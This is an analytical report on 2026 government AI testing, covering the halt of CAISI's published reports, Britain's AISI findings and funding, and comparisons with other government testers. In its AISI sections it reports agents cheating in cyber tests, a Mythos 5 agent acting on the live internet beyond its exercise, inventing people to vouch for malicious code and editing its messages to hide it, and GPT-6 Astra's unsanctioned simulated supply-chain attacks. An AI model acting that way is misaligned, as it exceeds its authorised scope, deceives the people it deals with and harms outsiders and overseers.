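The 40 evaluations and the published reports may hardly overlap, because NIST was counting evaluations under its agreements with developers and has announced no such agreement with a Chinese company. CAISI had also posted on NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* about red-teaming competitions and how models cheat in agent tests, but these posts mostly covered methods.

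CAISI already kept most of its findings about American models private. The Congressional Research Service notes that the first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. Developers also often gave CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and they would presumably be less willing to do so if they expected the results to be published.

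The June instruction therefore mainly caused a short break in an occasional series of reports on Chinese models, which the administration had liked. CAISI (2026) released its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, less than six weeks after the Journal's article. It had finished the work on 8 July, but the text gives Z.ai's stock market value as of 17 July, so someone was still editing it on the day of release. Nine days is long enough for officials elsewhere to have cleared it, though an ordinary final edit could also take that long. Fall resigned three days after the release, but the centre still published its Kimi K3 assessment three days later.

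Either someone made an exception for Chinese models or the halt had lapsed by July, and nobody has explained which. The reports then seem to have stopped again. On 24 November the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the latest news on the centre's NIST page, although the mandate on the same page still included leading "unclassified evaluations". The page is incomplete, since it omits the Kimi K3 report, but the Associated Press also wrote on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

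### Objections from OpenAI and Congress

In the week before the Journal's article, OpenAI had publicly called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the centre could do sophisticated testing. The Journal reported that OpenAI was among the companies that had talked to officials about preserving CAISI's power. OpenAI had its own reasons for this, as analysts told the paper that companies might worry about security officials judging their models risky and slowing their release. Still, if a CAISI result had offended a major developer that spring, it probably wasn't OpenAI.

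The first known objection from Congress came from a Republican, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, who wrote on 26 June to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's new role and asked them to let CAISI work alongside the agency and "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He argued mainly that CAISI had shown the public how Chinese models compared with American ones and where they were insecure. He cited the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the last published before the halt. His office made the letter public on 30 June with *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). The GLM-5.2 report appeared 17 days later, but there is no evidence that the letter caused its release.

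The Associated Press dates Congress's questions to August, which overlooks Budd. It was probably referring to Khanna's letter of 13 August, but that was one member's request for information about the missing propaganda results, which is narrower than the AP's description. Khanna also complained that CAISI had no permanent director, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026).

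The dates don't support the link Khanna made between the two complaints. CAISI had left out the propaganda results by 1 May, when Fall was director and the halt was weeks away.

### Towards the White House

On 12 October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to the Reuters summary published by CNA, a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leadership needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made. A senior Commerce official gave a friendlier account, saying that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre.

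If that is right, the invitation dates from about April, before the deleted announcement and the halt, and the White House was accepting an offer. But by October a Commerce official had good reason to present the department's loss of control as its own idea. An invitation in April is also hard to reconcile with the "knife fight" in May, unless Lutnick wanted to share the centre in order to keep it.

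The informal reporting line that the Associated Press described in November may be the same arrangement. The AP's sources wanted anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions, which suggests that people inside the centre were afraid but doesn't show what they feared.

There is a reasonable case for moving CAISI closer to the president, since someone who works for the president's science adviser is more likely to be present when decisions are made. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argued in July that CAISI had been sidelined, though it was not under threat. It said the centre was only peripherally involved in the decisions to restrict Anthropic's models and to delay GPT-5.6, and that neither officials nor companies had any legal duty to listen to it.

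CAISI might also get more money, because a White House office that depends on its work has a reason to ask for it. Transformer put the centre's funds at about $15 million for the year, including half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which is a precarious way to pay about 30 staff. Kratsios had already told lawmakers that the centre would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

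There are also drawbacks. Three people are about a tenth of the staff, and as senior officials they probably account for much more than a tenth of its experience. Congress would still have to approve any new appropriation. Officials who have publicly promised American dominance in AI would see bad results first. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the AP that the administration was treating model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy. More money would improve the tests but wouldn't require anyone to publish the results.

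Cairncross, the official most closely associated with the halt, lost his post in November. The New Republic's *Trump Team Axes Cybersecurity Official at the Worst Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, would replace him. One person told the Journal that Trump had favoured firing Cairncross because he couldn't do the job effectively. The change came during a series of technology outages. The article does not mention CAISI.

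His departure will help show how far the halt depended on him. If reports on models resume within a few months, the halt was probably his own policy. If they don't, the cause will be less clear, because an official from the Pentagon may also prefer classified testing.

### Why officials stopped the reports

Officials may have feared that the results would help attackers, wanted to take testing away from a rival office, or wanted to hide embarrassing results. Only the last motive could count as retaliation.

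The first two explanations fit the timing best. The halt came about a week after the executive order and a month after the White House had the announcement deleted. The last finding published before the halt, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, was more than five weeks old by then. That report found that the Chinese model cost less than an American one in most tests, so it could conceivably have triggered the halt. But the GLM-5.2 report, which found China less far behind, came out while the halt was supposedly in force.

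An unpublished result could also have triggered the halt in publishing. Transformer reports that Fall's office seems to have tested Anthropic's new model days before the government forced it offline on 12 June. But the Journal reported the halt on 9 June, the day Anthropic released the model, so CAISI would have needed the result before the release. The government did have access to the model before then, but no one has reported such a result.

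Officials said CAISI should wait while agencies carried out the order. That reason was plausible in June and July but much weaker by November, three months after the deadline for the new process. Security is also a poor explanation for some of what officials did. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report includes cyber scores for Mythos Preview without its filters, and those were the scores to withhold if officials were worried about revealing how well American models can hack. Six days later, the Kimi K3 report left the American models unnamed, possibly because someone had tightened the rules or because the models were unreleased.

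The scores would be of limited use to a criminal, who would learn which model to try but not how to get past its safeguards. They would be more useful to a foreign government trying to judge how far ahead America was. A report that described a working jailbreak would be dangerous to publish, but CAISI could have left out the method and published the rest.

The selectivity of the restrictions is the best evidence for a struggle between offices. The deleted announcement contained no test results, so removing it did not keep anything from hackers. Keeping CAISI out of meetings between agencies didn't protect anything either, especially since its agreements with developers already allowed testing in classified settings. Both steps make sense if the aim was to weaken a rival office. Some administration officials interpreted the halt the same way, telling the Journal that Cairncross and his allies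 wanted more say over evaluation and that the executive order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. These sources may well have been on the losing side, but the proposal for an intelligence-run centre and the May deletion support their account.

The halt can't explain why both reports published in July were about Chinese models, because CAISI had already followed that pattern for most of the previous year. The pattern therefore doesn't support the third explanation, which also doesn't fit the motives of the people who ordered the halt. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for security to count for more in model evaluation. The people with most reason to hide an American company's failures were those who feared that testing would slow the industry down, and the Journal does not name any of them as having ordered the halt.

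Finally, officials would probably have acted even without a particular finding. The fight over testing was public by early May, and the White House had already forced one deletion to make room for the order.

The main reason for the order was probably a struggle between offices (about 55%), rather than security (35%) or a wish to control unwelcome results (10%). These motives can overlap, since an official who thinks a model is dangerous may sincerely believe that his own office should test it. There is perhaps a 5% chance that a specific CAISI result prompted the order. Learning which reports were awaiting release on 9 June would change that estimate most. A finished report on a serious fault in an American model would make retaliation much more likely, while a queue of reports on Chinese models would nearly rule it out.

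Anthropic's own announcement that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release publicly started this chain of events. An alarming cyber result from CAISI would probably have a similar effect, and officials would respond by classifying the work or moving it to another agency, without needing to dismiss anyone. Whatever the reason for the halt, it also makes later suppression easier, because an official who dislikes a result about an American model can leave the existing instruction in place instead of ordering the centre to withhold the result.

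## Britain: a new name in 2025, stark warnings and more money in 2026

When officials told CAISI to stop publishing in June 2026, none of them publicly objected to its findings. Over the next six months its British counterpart, AISI, published worse news about American models than CAISI ever had, and British ministers gave it more money and a larger part in their plans. Britain had earlier looked no friendlier to this work than the United States. It removed "safety" from its institute's name in February 2025, more than three months before Washington did.

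### The change of name

Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The government said AISI would concentrate on serious risks to national security and on crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team, run jointly with the Home Office, would study how criminals use AI, for instance to commit fraud or make images of child sexual abuse.

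Kyle argued that the public needed protection from people who would turn AI against them and British institutions. He also said that AISI's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. The record mostly supports them. AISI's first test results, published in May 2024, covered cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomy and safeguards (Computer Weekly, *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*), but not bias.

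Critics saw the renaming as a concession to the Trump administration, and its timing gave them good grounds for saying so. Three days earlier, JD Vance had told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, was due in Washington at the end of the month. His government wanted American companies to invest in Britain and hoped to escape American tariffs. On the day of the renaming, it also announced a cooperation agreement with Anthropic. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how AI affects society, objected to the explicit exclusion of bias.

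No finding is known to have prompted the name change. The AI Security Institute's *Blog* lists what it published in the preceding three months, including tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, run jointly with the American institute. It also published papers on evaluating safeguards and on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use in a given setting. The most awkward results it had released were by then nine months old. In May 2024 it reported that all five models it tested were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, and the then Conservative government announced a San Francisco office for it at the same time. There is perhaps a one in fifty chance that a particular result prompted the renaming.

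"Refocusing" is therefore the right word. The government probably had an American audience partly in mind, though it could also sincerely have wanted AISI to work on security. The exclusion was also looser than it sounded. In September 2025 AISI published a study of whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, and in December *Science* published its research on how AI models persuade people. Both subjects are close to the arguments over free speech that the government had seemed to be avoiding. But none of the titles that AISI lists up to late October 2026 mentions discrimination.

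### Agents on the live internet

AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, described early signs of the abilities models would need to act on their own, but no harmful or spontaneous behaviour in any model AISI had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. AISI deliberately presented the report as evidence and not as advice to ministers. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, praised it.

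AISI's findings were worse by July 2026. It found that every model in its cyber evaluations tried to cheat at least some of the time, meaning the model took a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests. These attempts broke the rules of an exercise, but two weeks later AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own tests had taken action against real people.

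The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking challenge inside a cyber range, a simulated network built for such tests. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models to compare an old range with a new one. It gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with attacks. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted on the live internet without authorisation, and AISI counted 19 such actions in total.

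| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented people to vouch for the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems, stopped every run within an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm. AISI said it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

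The rate for Mythos 5, about one run in five, should be discounted somewhat because the nine runs were not nine independent decisions to break the rules. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity by one agent, which also left accounts and material that later agents found and used. AISI could not say when the agent understood that its targets were real and called its evidence on that point mixed.

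AISI was partly at fault. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within its scope, although other agents misbehaved with correct instructions. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time.

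This gave the government an easy excuse to punish AISI, because a state laboratory had allowed hacking agents to bother members of the public. Ministers could have ordered it to stop testing until an inquiry had finished, or replaced its director, and either step would have looked like ordinary accountability. There is no sign that they considered doing so. AISI said it intended to have METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review the incident independently, and on 1 October it published an update on the security of its tests.

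The companies did not attack AISI either. It had admitted its mistakes first, which left them little to add. According to *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Shivam, 2026), both companies published their own accounts of the incident, and Anthropic stressed that the models had been running without their normal safeguards. OpenAI noted that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet, but it credited AISI with identifying this as a possible cause.

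### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

On 28 September AISI published a result that was more awkward for OpenAI. It had tested GPT-6 Astra, the company's new flagship, in a simulation with chances to attack targets outside the assigned task. Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks reach a target through software it relies on. Nobody outside the simulation was at risk.

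OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims nearly the opposite, that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Both could be right, since OpenAI used a new suite of evaluations while AISI looked at one kind of serious breach. If AISI counted only completed attacks, Astra's higher rate may also reflect its greater skill, because a better hacker finishes more of the attacks it starts. A user whose supplier has been attacked may not care about the distinction, but OpenAI could have emphasised it to discredit the test. The company is not known to have complained publicly.

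### Money in October and a letter in November

The government announced the extra money on 24 October, ahead of its Budget. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, AISI would get another £120 million. That is nearly two years' spending at its reported rate. A new national AI Biosecurity Lab would get £100 million. Narayan said that Britain had to stay ahead of threats "from cyberattacks to biological risks".

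It is hard to say how much AISI's findings contributed to this. Two days earlier, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, but the Treasury settles Budget measures over weeks, so the shutdowns came too late to matter much. Even without AISI's findings, the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic would have given ministers most of the same reasons to spend. The August report plainly did not hurt AISI's case for funding and probably helped it.

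The strongest warning came in a private briefing that the government chose to make public. AISI's directors wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on 29 November. The next day Burnham, who had been prime minister since July, read part of it to the Liaison Committee, a panel of senior MPs. The part he read included the directors' belief, which they called highly uncertain, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". His office published the full letter that afternoon.

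The directors based their warning largely on the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI. They wrote that self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The warning was a forecast by people with unusual access to the models, not a test result, and the publicly quoted passages do not single out any company.

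Burnham built a programme around it. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that he asked AISI to publish the letter and announces a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also wants the G20, which Britain leads in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on human control, openness about risks, checks by independent experts, and keeping AI from people who would misuse it. AISI would draft international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting and offer its expertise to other countries. The Budget had also put £500 million into frontier testing, cyber defence and protecting public services, which presumably includes AISI's £120 million.

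In June, American officials had used their control over publication to withhold CAISI's work from the public. Burnham used the same power to put AISI's work before Parliament, but he could have kept the letter private if he had disliked it.

### Why alarm paid

The companies named in the findings were American. No British minister had to answer for how Mythos 5 or Astra behaved, and Britain has no developer of comparable size that could complain to the Treasury about lost jobs. London-based Google DeepMind comes closest, but it belongs to an American company, and the August totals were for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, not its models.

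The politics had also changed quickly. Shortly before Burnham took office, Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* concluded that AI was not a priority for him. By 9 September the Liberal Democrat leader was asking him about AI at Prime Minister's Questions, and Burnham had already given Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table, as LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reported. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, was calling for an international treaty. In November a cyberattack forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline, and Burnham said AI tools had helped the attackers. He told MPs that the speed with which AI had risen as an issue was "unbelievable". This is evidence about politicians more than voters, but politicians seldom spend so much time on a subject they think nobody cares about.

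Burnham also needed AISI for his diplomacy. At the United Nations in September he had argued that it should play a leading part in AI safety worldwide, and he wanted Britain to act as an "honest broker" between other countries, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. AISI was the main thing he had to offer those countries, so cutting its funds or silencing it would have hurt his plans, whatever he thought of a particular report.

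The companies also had reasons to go along with the warnings. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the day before the date on the letter. On the day the letter was published, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to an Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV. After that announcement, Anthropic could hardly denounce a government laboratory for saying that AI is difficult to control.

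These conditions are unusual, and some may not last. The British record is good evidence that a government will tolerate alarming findings that concern other people's products and support a policy it already favours, but much weaker evidence that AISI could safely publish something that embarrassed the prime minister.

The sharpest criticism of AISI at home that autumn was about its courtesy and accountability to MPs, not its results. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026), a committee of MPs, complained that AISI had left the committee's request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date during the party conference recess. MPs can make the job difficult for a director who ignores them.

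### How a company can punish AISI

British ministers control AISI's budget and its permission to publish, but AISI depends on American companies for the models it tests, and a developer that dislikes a finding can withhold its next model.

AISI's August findings came from models with their cyber classifiers switched off, which the institute could arrange only as a trusted partner of the developers. A developer could also take the milder step of leaving those classifiers on, or of supplying the model a few days before release instead of a few weeks, and still truthfully say that it cooperated with AISI. The institute would probably find less, and outsiders who saw the thinner report might conclude that the new model was safer.

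One event in 2026 looks like a reprisal of this kind. On 1 September, four weeks after AISI attributed 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, and similar American bodies did get access. OpenAI, which came out of the August report much better, let AISI test Astra before release that same week.

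Retaliation is the less likely explanation, though. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of the Business and Trade Committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to it, so the restriction did not single out the institute. After the June export controls, any company would be careful about sending its next model abroad. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw a "wider protectionist shift" and did not allege retaliation. There is perhaps a one in fifteen chance that AISI's August report was a main reason for the decision.

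Washington's request later that month is easier to explain. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that it came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which under Sean Cairncross had helped to halt CAISI's reports in June. A senior American official said that the government wanted to review the models and secure its own systems first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". Astra seems to be an exception, unless American testers had finished with it before AISI started. Either way, the office had spent months trying to control testing in Washington, so it had an obvious reason to want to see the models first, even without a British finding to provoke it.

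The order of events is also evidence against a reprisal. AISI published its result on Astra four days after Politico reported the request, while the restriction was still in force. If American officials had been punishing AISI for embarrassing American companies, this would have given them a reason to prolong the restriction, but they dropped it within two weeks. The reversal signalled a softer American stance on international safety work, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Two days before news of it broke, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents. When Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", he was criticising Burnham's diplomacy. No American official is known to have complained publicly about AISI's findings on Mythos 5 or Astra.

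AISI does not seem to have become more timid. On 23 October, less than two weeks after the reversal, it published a further investigation into why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack in July, and named the model again. It published no new pre-release test of a named American model between the Astra result and 26 October, but four weeks is too short to show a change.

Withholding a model out of spite would also harm the company. The Financial Times reported Anthropic's decision within days, and the prime minister then had to answer a question about it in the Commons. Developers benefit from AISI's good opinion too. In June, when Anthropic was defending Fable 5 against the American government, it cited the hours AISI had spent attacking the model's safeguards. A company that wants to cite an independent tester in its next crisis has some reason to tolerate that tester's bad news. Cavanaugh and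 Camilleri are less comfortable, and argue that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted and should deepen work that relies less on such access.

### What London might not reward

The British record has no finding about the government itself. Suppose AISI discovered that an assistant used by a ministry disclosed people's benefit records, or gave worse advice to one group of claimants. The minister responsible would be in the same government as the minister who oversees AISI. Officials could withhold the result on security grounds, which would be quite reasonable at first, because publishing the fault would help attackers until somebody fixed it. That argument would be very persuasive after the attack on the work and pensions ministry. Officials could also say that the second result was not AISI's business, because its focus excludes bias.

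A reassuring finding could also cause trouble. Burnham has told Parliament that the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point, and he has put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 year. If AISI reported in mid-2027 that control techniques were improving faster than expected, opponents of the Manchester Compact would quote the report against him. Ministers would be unlikely to punish anyone for good news, but they might delay the report until after the summit or ask for a more cautious summary. Even without pressure from ministers, testers may hesitate over such a result because alarm has brought in £120 million.

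The table gives rough chances that AISI would suffer a reprisal within a year of publishing each kind of finding. The middle column covers British ministers suppressing later results, removing a director or cutting funds. The last column covers a developer or the American government withholding a new model because of the finding.

| Finding that AISI publishes | Reprisal by British ministers | Loss of access to a model |
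|---|---|---|
| Serious fault in an American developer's model | About 1 in 100 | About 1 in 10 |
| Serious fault in an AI system used by the British government | About 1 in 8 | About 1 in 20 |
| Evidence that loss of control is less likely than Burnham has suggested | About 1 in 25 | Below 1 in 100 |

The 1 in 10 would fall if AISI's access had a legal basis, and rise if another British finding reached an American official who was already looking for a reason to keep models in the United States. The 1 in 8 is the least certain figure, because AISI has not published a finding of a serious fault in a government system. It also applies only if such a finding is published, and this is the kind of British finding most likely to stay private.

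## What happened to other government testers and auditors

AISI has never published a serious fault in something its own ministers had promised would work. American weapons testers, auditors and intelligence analysts do this routinely, and it angered politicians long before anyone tested AI. Five cases, four from 2025 and one from 1995, are close enough to CAISI's position to help with a forecast. In one, an office lost about three-quarters of its authorised posts. In another, the threatened cut never happened, and a third was probably not a reprisal.

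### The Pentagon's weapons testers

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judges whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created it in 1983, and it reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. It must approve test plans and report results for any programme that costs more than $525 million to develop or $3 billion to buy. Like CAISI, it cannot stop a project that does badly.

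Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, has an official price of $175 billion and easily qualified for oversight by DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office. According to Bertrand's CNN report, *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing*, DOT&E put the shield on its oversight list at the end of April 2025. Days later Elon Musk's cost-cutting team asked DOT&E for a meeting, and team members seemed surprised that the law required so much of the office's work. Musk's company SpaceX was competing for a role in Golden Dome. Officials who feared that testing would slow the project took their concerns to the White House, according to Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025). One source said the testers heard that Golden Dome "needed to be successful for Mr. Trump".

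On 27 May, about four weeks after the listing, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), put the office's senior executives on leave, ended its contractors' work within seven days and appointed a new acting director. Hegseth cited an internal review that had found redundant work, and said the reorganization would save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon's chief spokesman told CNN that the decision had "nothing to do with Golden Dome".

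The office lost more than half its people by either of two counts of its original size. Military Times reported 94 staff in total, while a later audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, found 126 authorised civilian posts.

The timing, the anonymous accounts and the lack of a review suggest retaliation. A year after the cut, the Pentagon had still given Congress no analysis to justify it, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). But the officials who described the motive mostly sympathised with the testers, and some also described an older quarrel between the office and the armed services. "It's a perfect storm," one told the trade publication Defense News. Hegseth also wanted to speed up weapons buying generally. In November he announced an overhaul of the whole system and said he meant to "increase acquisition risk in order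 to decrease operational risk", according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

The staffing figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) don't fit the retaliation theory well. The unit for space and strategic warfare, which would presumably oversee Golden Dome, fell from 14 civilian posts to 3 in June 2025 but was back to 9 by January 2026. Over the same period, the land warfare unit fell from 19 posts to 4 and recovered only to 5. An official who mainly wanted to stop testers from scrutinising missile defence would probably not have let the space unit recover more than the land unit.

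DOT&E dropped 94 programmes from its oversight list in August 2025, and the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) pointed out that several were satellite and radar systems that could feed into Golden Dome. GAO found ordinary reasons for some removals, such as finished tests and cancelled programmes. There is perhaps a two in three chance that Golden Dome was a main reason for the cut. If it was, the reprisal came before the testers had found anything wrong with the missile shield.

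Two former Pentagon officials, Frank Kendall and William LaPlante, praised the office's honesty in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. In September a Republican-controlled Senate panel wanted the office to oversee an assessment of Golden Dome, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Panel Wants Embattled Test Office To Evaluate Golden Dome* (2025). Congress then passed a law that requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. Staffing recovered to 45 civilian posts. But staff told GAO that they had too many programmes to cover, some in fields they did not know, and that this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. GAO did not identify a case of this happening.

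The office suffered a second setback 14 months after the first. On 30 July 2026 its new director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) reports that the department said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into profiles of American weaknesses. That worry could be sincere for new reports, but it is harder to believe for a report from 2003, which any interested government could have copied long ago.

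The law requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified version of its annual report, which is also supposed to appear online. At her nomination hearing, Henninger had promised to inform the public "to the maximum extent possible". Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) quoted a budget analyst who thought it "suspicious" that officials had gutted the office before asking for a huge increase in spending. As with the order that halted CAISI's reports, the people who cited security had other reasons to prefer silence. The House bill to write CAISI into law would give it less protection than DOT&E had from its statute, its duty to publish and its supporters in both parties.

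### The auditors of withheld money

GAO works for Congress, and the president cannot dismiss its head. One of its jobs is to judge whether a president has broken the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which limits his power to withhold money Congress has approved. In May 2025 GAO ruled that the administration had broken the law by withholding funds for electric-vehicle chargers, and it later issued further rulings.

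On 22 June, a month after the first ruling, House Republicans published a spending bill that would cut GAO's funding by $396.5 million, to $415.4 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Deep Cuts to GAO Proposed in House Legislative Spending Measure* (2025). The full committee approved the bill 34 to 28 on party lines, according to Roll Call's *House appropriators approve Legislative Branch bill with GAO cuts* (2025). Democrats called the cut political retribution.

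The Republican majority gave fiscal restraint as its reason. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY26 Legislative Branch Appropriations Act* put the whole bill just $51 million below the previous year's level. GAO's proposed cut was nearly eight times that, so the rest of the bill must have grown by about $345 million. The bill also contained a section that would stop GAO from enforcing the impoundment law. Democrats tried to remove it, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Fiscal Year 2026 Legislative Branch Full Committee Markup Roll Call Votes*. That section was not needed to save money. There is perhaps a nine in ten chance that the rulings were a main reason for the proposed cut.

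The cut did not become law. Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026) shows that GAO had $811.9 million for fiscal 2026, the same as the year before. The 2025 bill was therefore an attempted reprisal, though the threat may still have done harm if experienced auditors left for safer jobs. In May 2026 the committee tried again, proposing to cut GAO's budget by about a quarter and ban it from suing the administration over withheld money. By then GAO was also auditing the damage to the Pentagon's testers.

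A few conservatives thought the first cut went too far. The Washington Stand accepted that Congress could tell GAO to leave the president alone, but warned that losing half its budget would force GAO to give up much of its other oversight work. Similarly, a critic who dislikes one kind of finding from a testing body can ban the work that produces it without destroying the whole organisation, and may meet less resistance than by cutting its whole budget.

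### Two intelligence assessments

In March 2025 Trump invoked a wartime law to deport alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, saying the gang was invading the United States at the direction of Venezuela's government. The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, concluded in April that Venezuela's government probably was not directing the gang. The assessment became public in early May.

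On 13 May Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, fired the National Intelligence Council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Lillis's *Gabbard fires two senior intelligence officials focused on assessing threats to US* described them as the council's top two career officials. The Hill's *Gabbard fires top National Intelligence Council officials* reported that Gabbard also moved the council from the CIA's offices to her own. Her spokesperson said the firings would help end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence, according to Defense One's *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump's Venezuela-gang claims* (2025).

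This is the best-documented reprisal of the five cases, because written evidence predates the dismissals. Later in May, The New York Times reported on emails in which Gabbard's acting chief of staff had asked analysts to rework the assessment so that nobody could use it against her or the president. There is perhaps an 85% chance that the finding was a main reason for the dismissals. The other 15% allows for earlier distrust of the council's leaders, whom Gabbard had inherited from the previous administration.

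The Iran case is less clear. After American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Trump said they had been "obliterated". Within days, the press obtained an early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which estimated that the strikes had delayed the programme by only a few months. Hegseth and others attacked the leak and stressed that the agency had little confidence in its estimate. In August, Hegseth removed the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Officials cited a loss of confidence and did not elaborate.

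The assessment was probably the main reason for Kruse's dismissal (about 60%), since few other public events would explain a loss of confidence in him in particular. But Hegseth dismissed two other senior officers the same day, neither of whom was involved in the assessment, and he had been replacing generals and admirals all year. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, complained that the administration was treating intelligence as a test of loyalty.

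### Car-safety engineers and back surgeons

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration was investigating Tesla's driver-assistance software when the government-wide dismissals of recent hires reached the agency in February 2025. It lost a few dozen people, and its small automated-driving team lost an unusually large share of its staff. Tesla's chief executive was running the cost-cutting effort, which makes the arrangement look very suspicious.

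But the team was new, so more of its members were still on probation, and it would have lost many of them under the same rule whoever owned Tesla. The dismissals did not clearly help Tesla either, because it wants to sell cars without steering wheels and needs agency staff to process its exemptions. The investigations continued, and in October the agency opened a large new one into traffic violations by cars using Tesla's software. There is perhaps a one in ten chance that the investigations were a main reason for the dismissals. The Transportation Department's decision in April to loosen a crash-reporting rule that Tesla disliked looks more like a favour to the company than the dismissals do.

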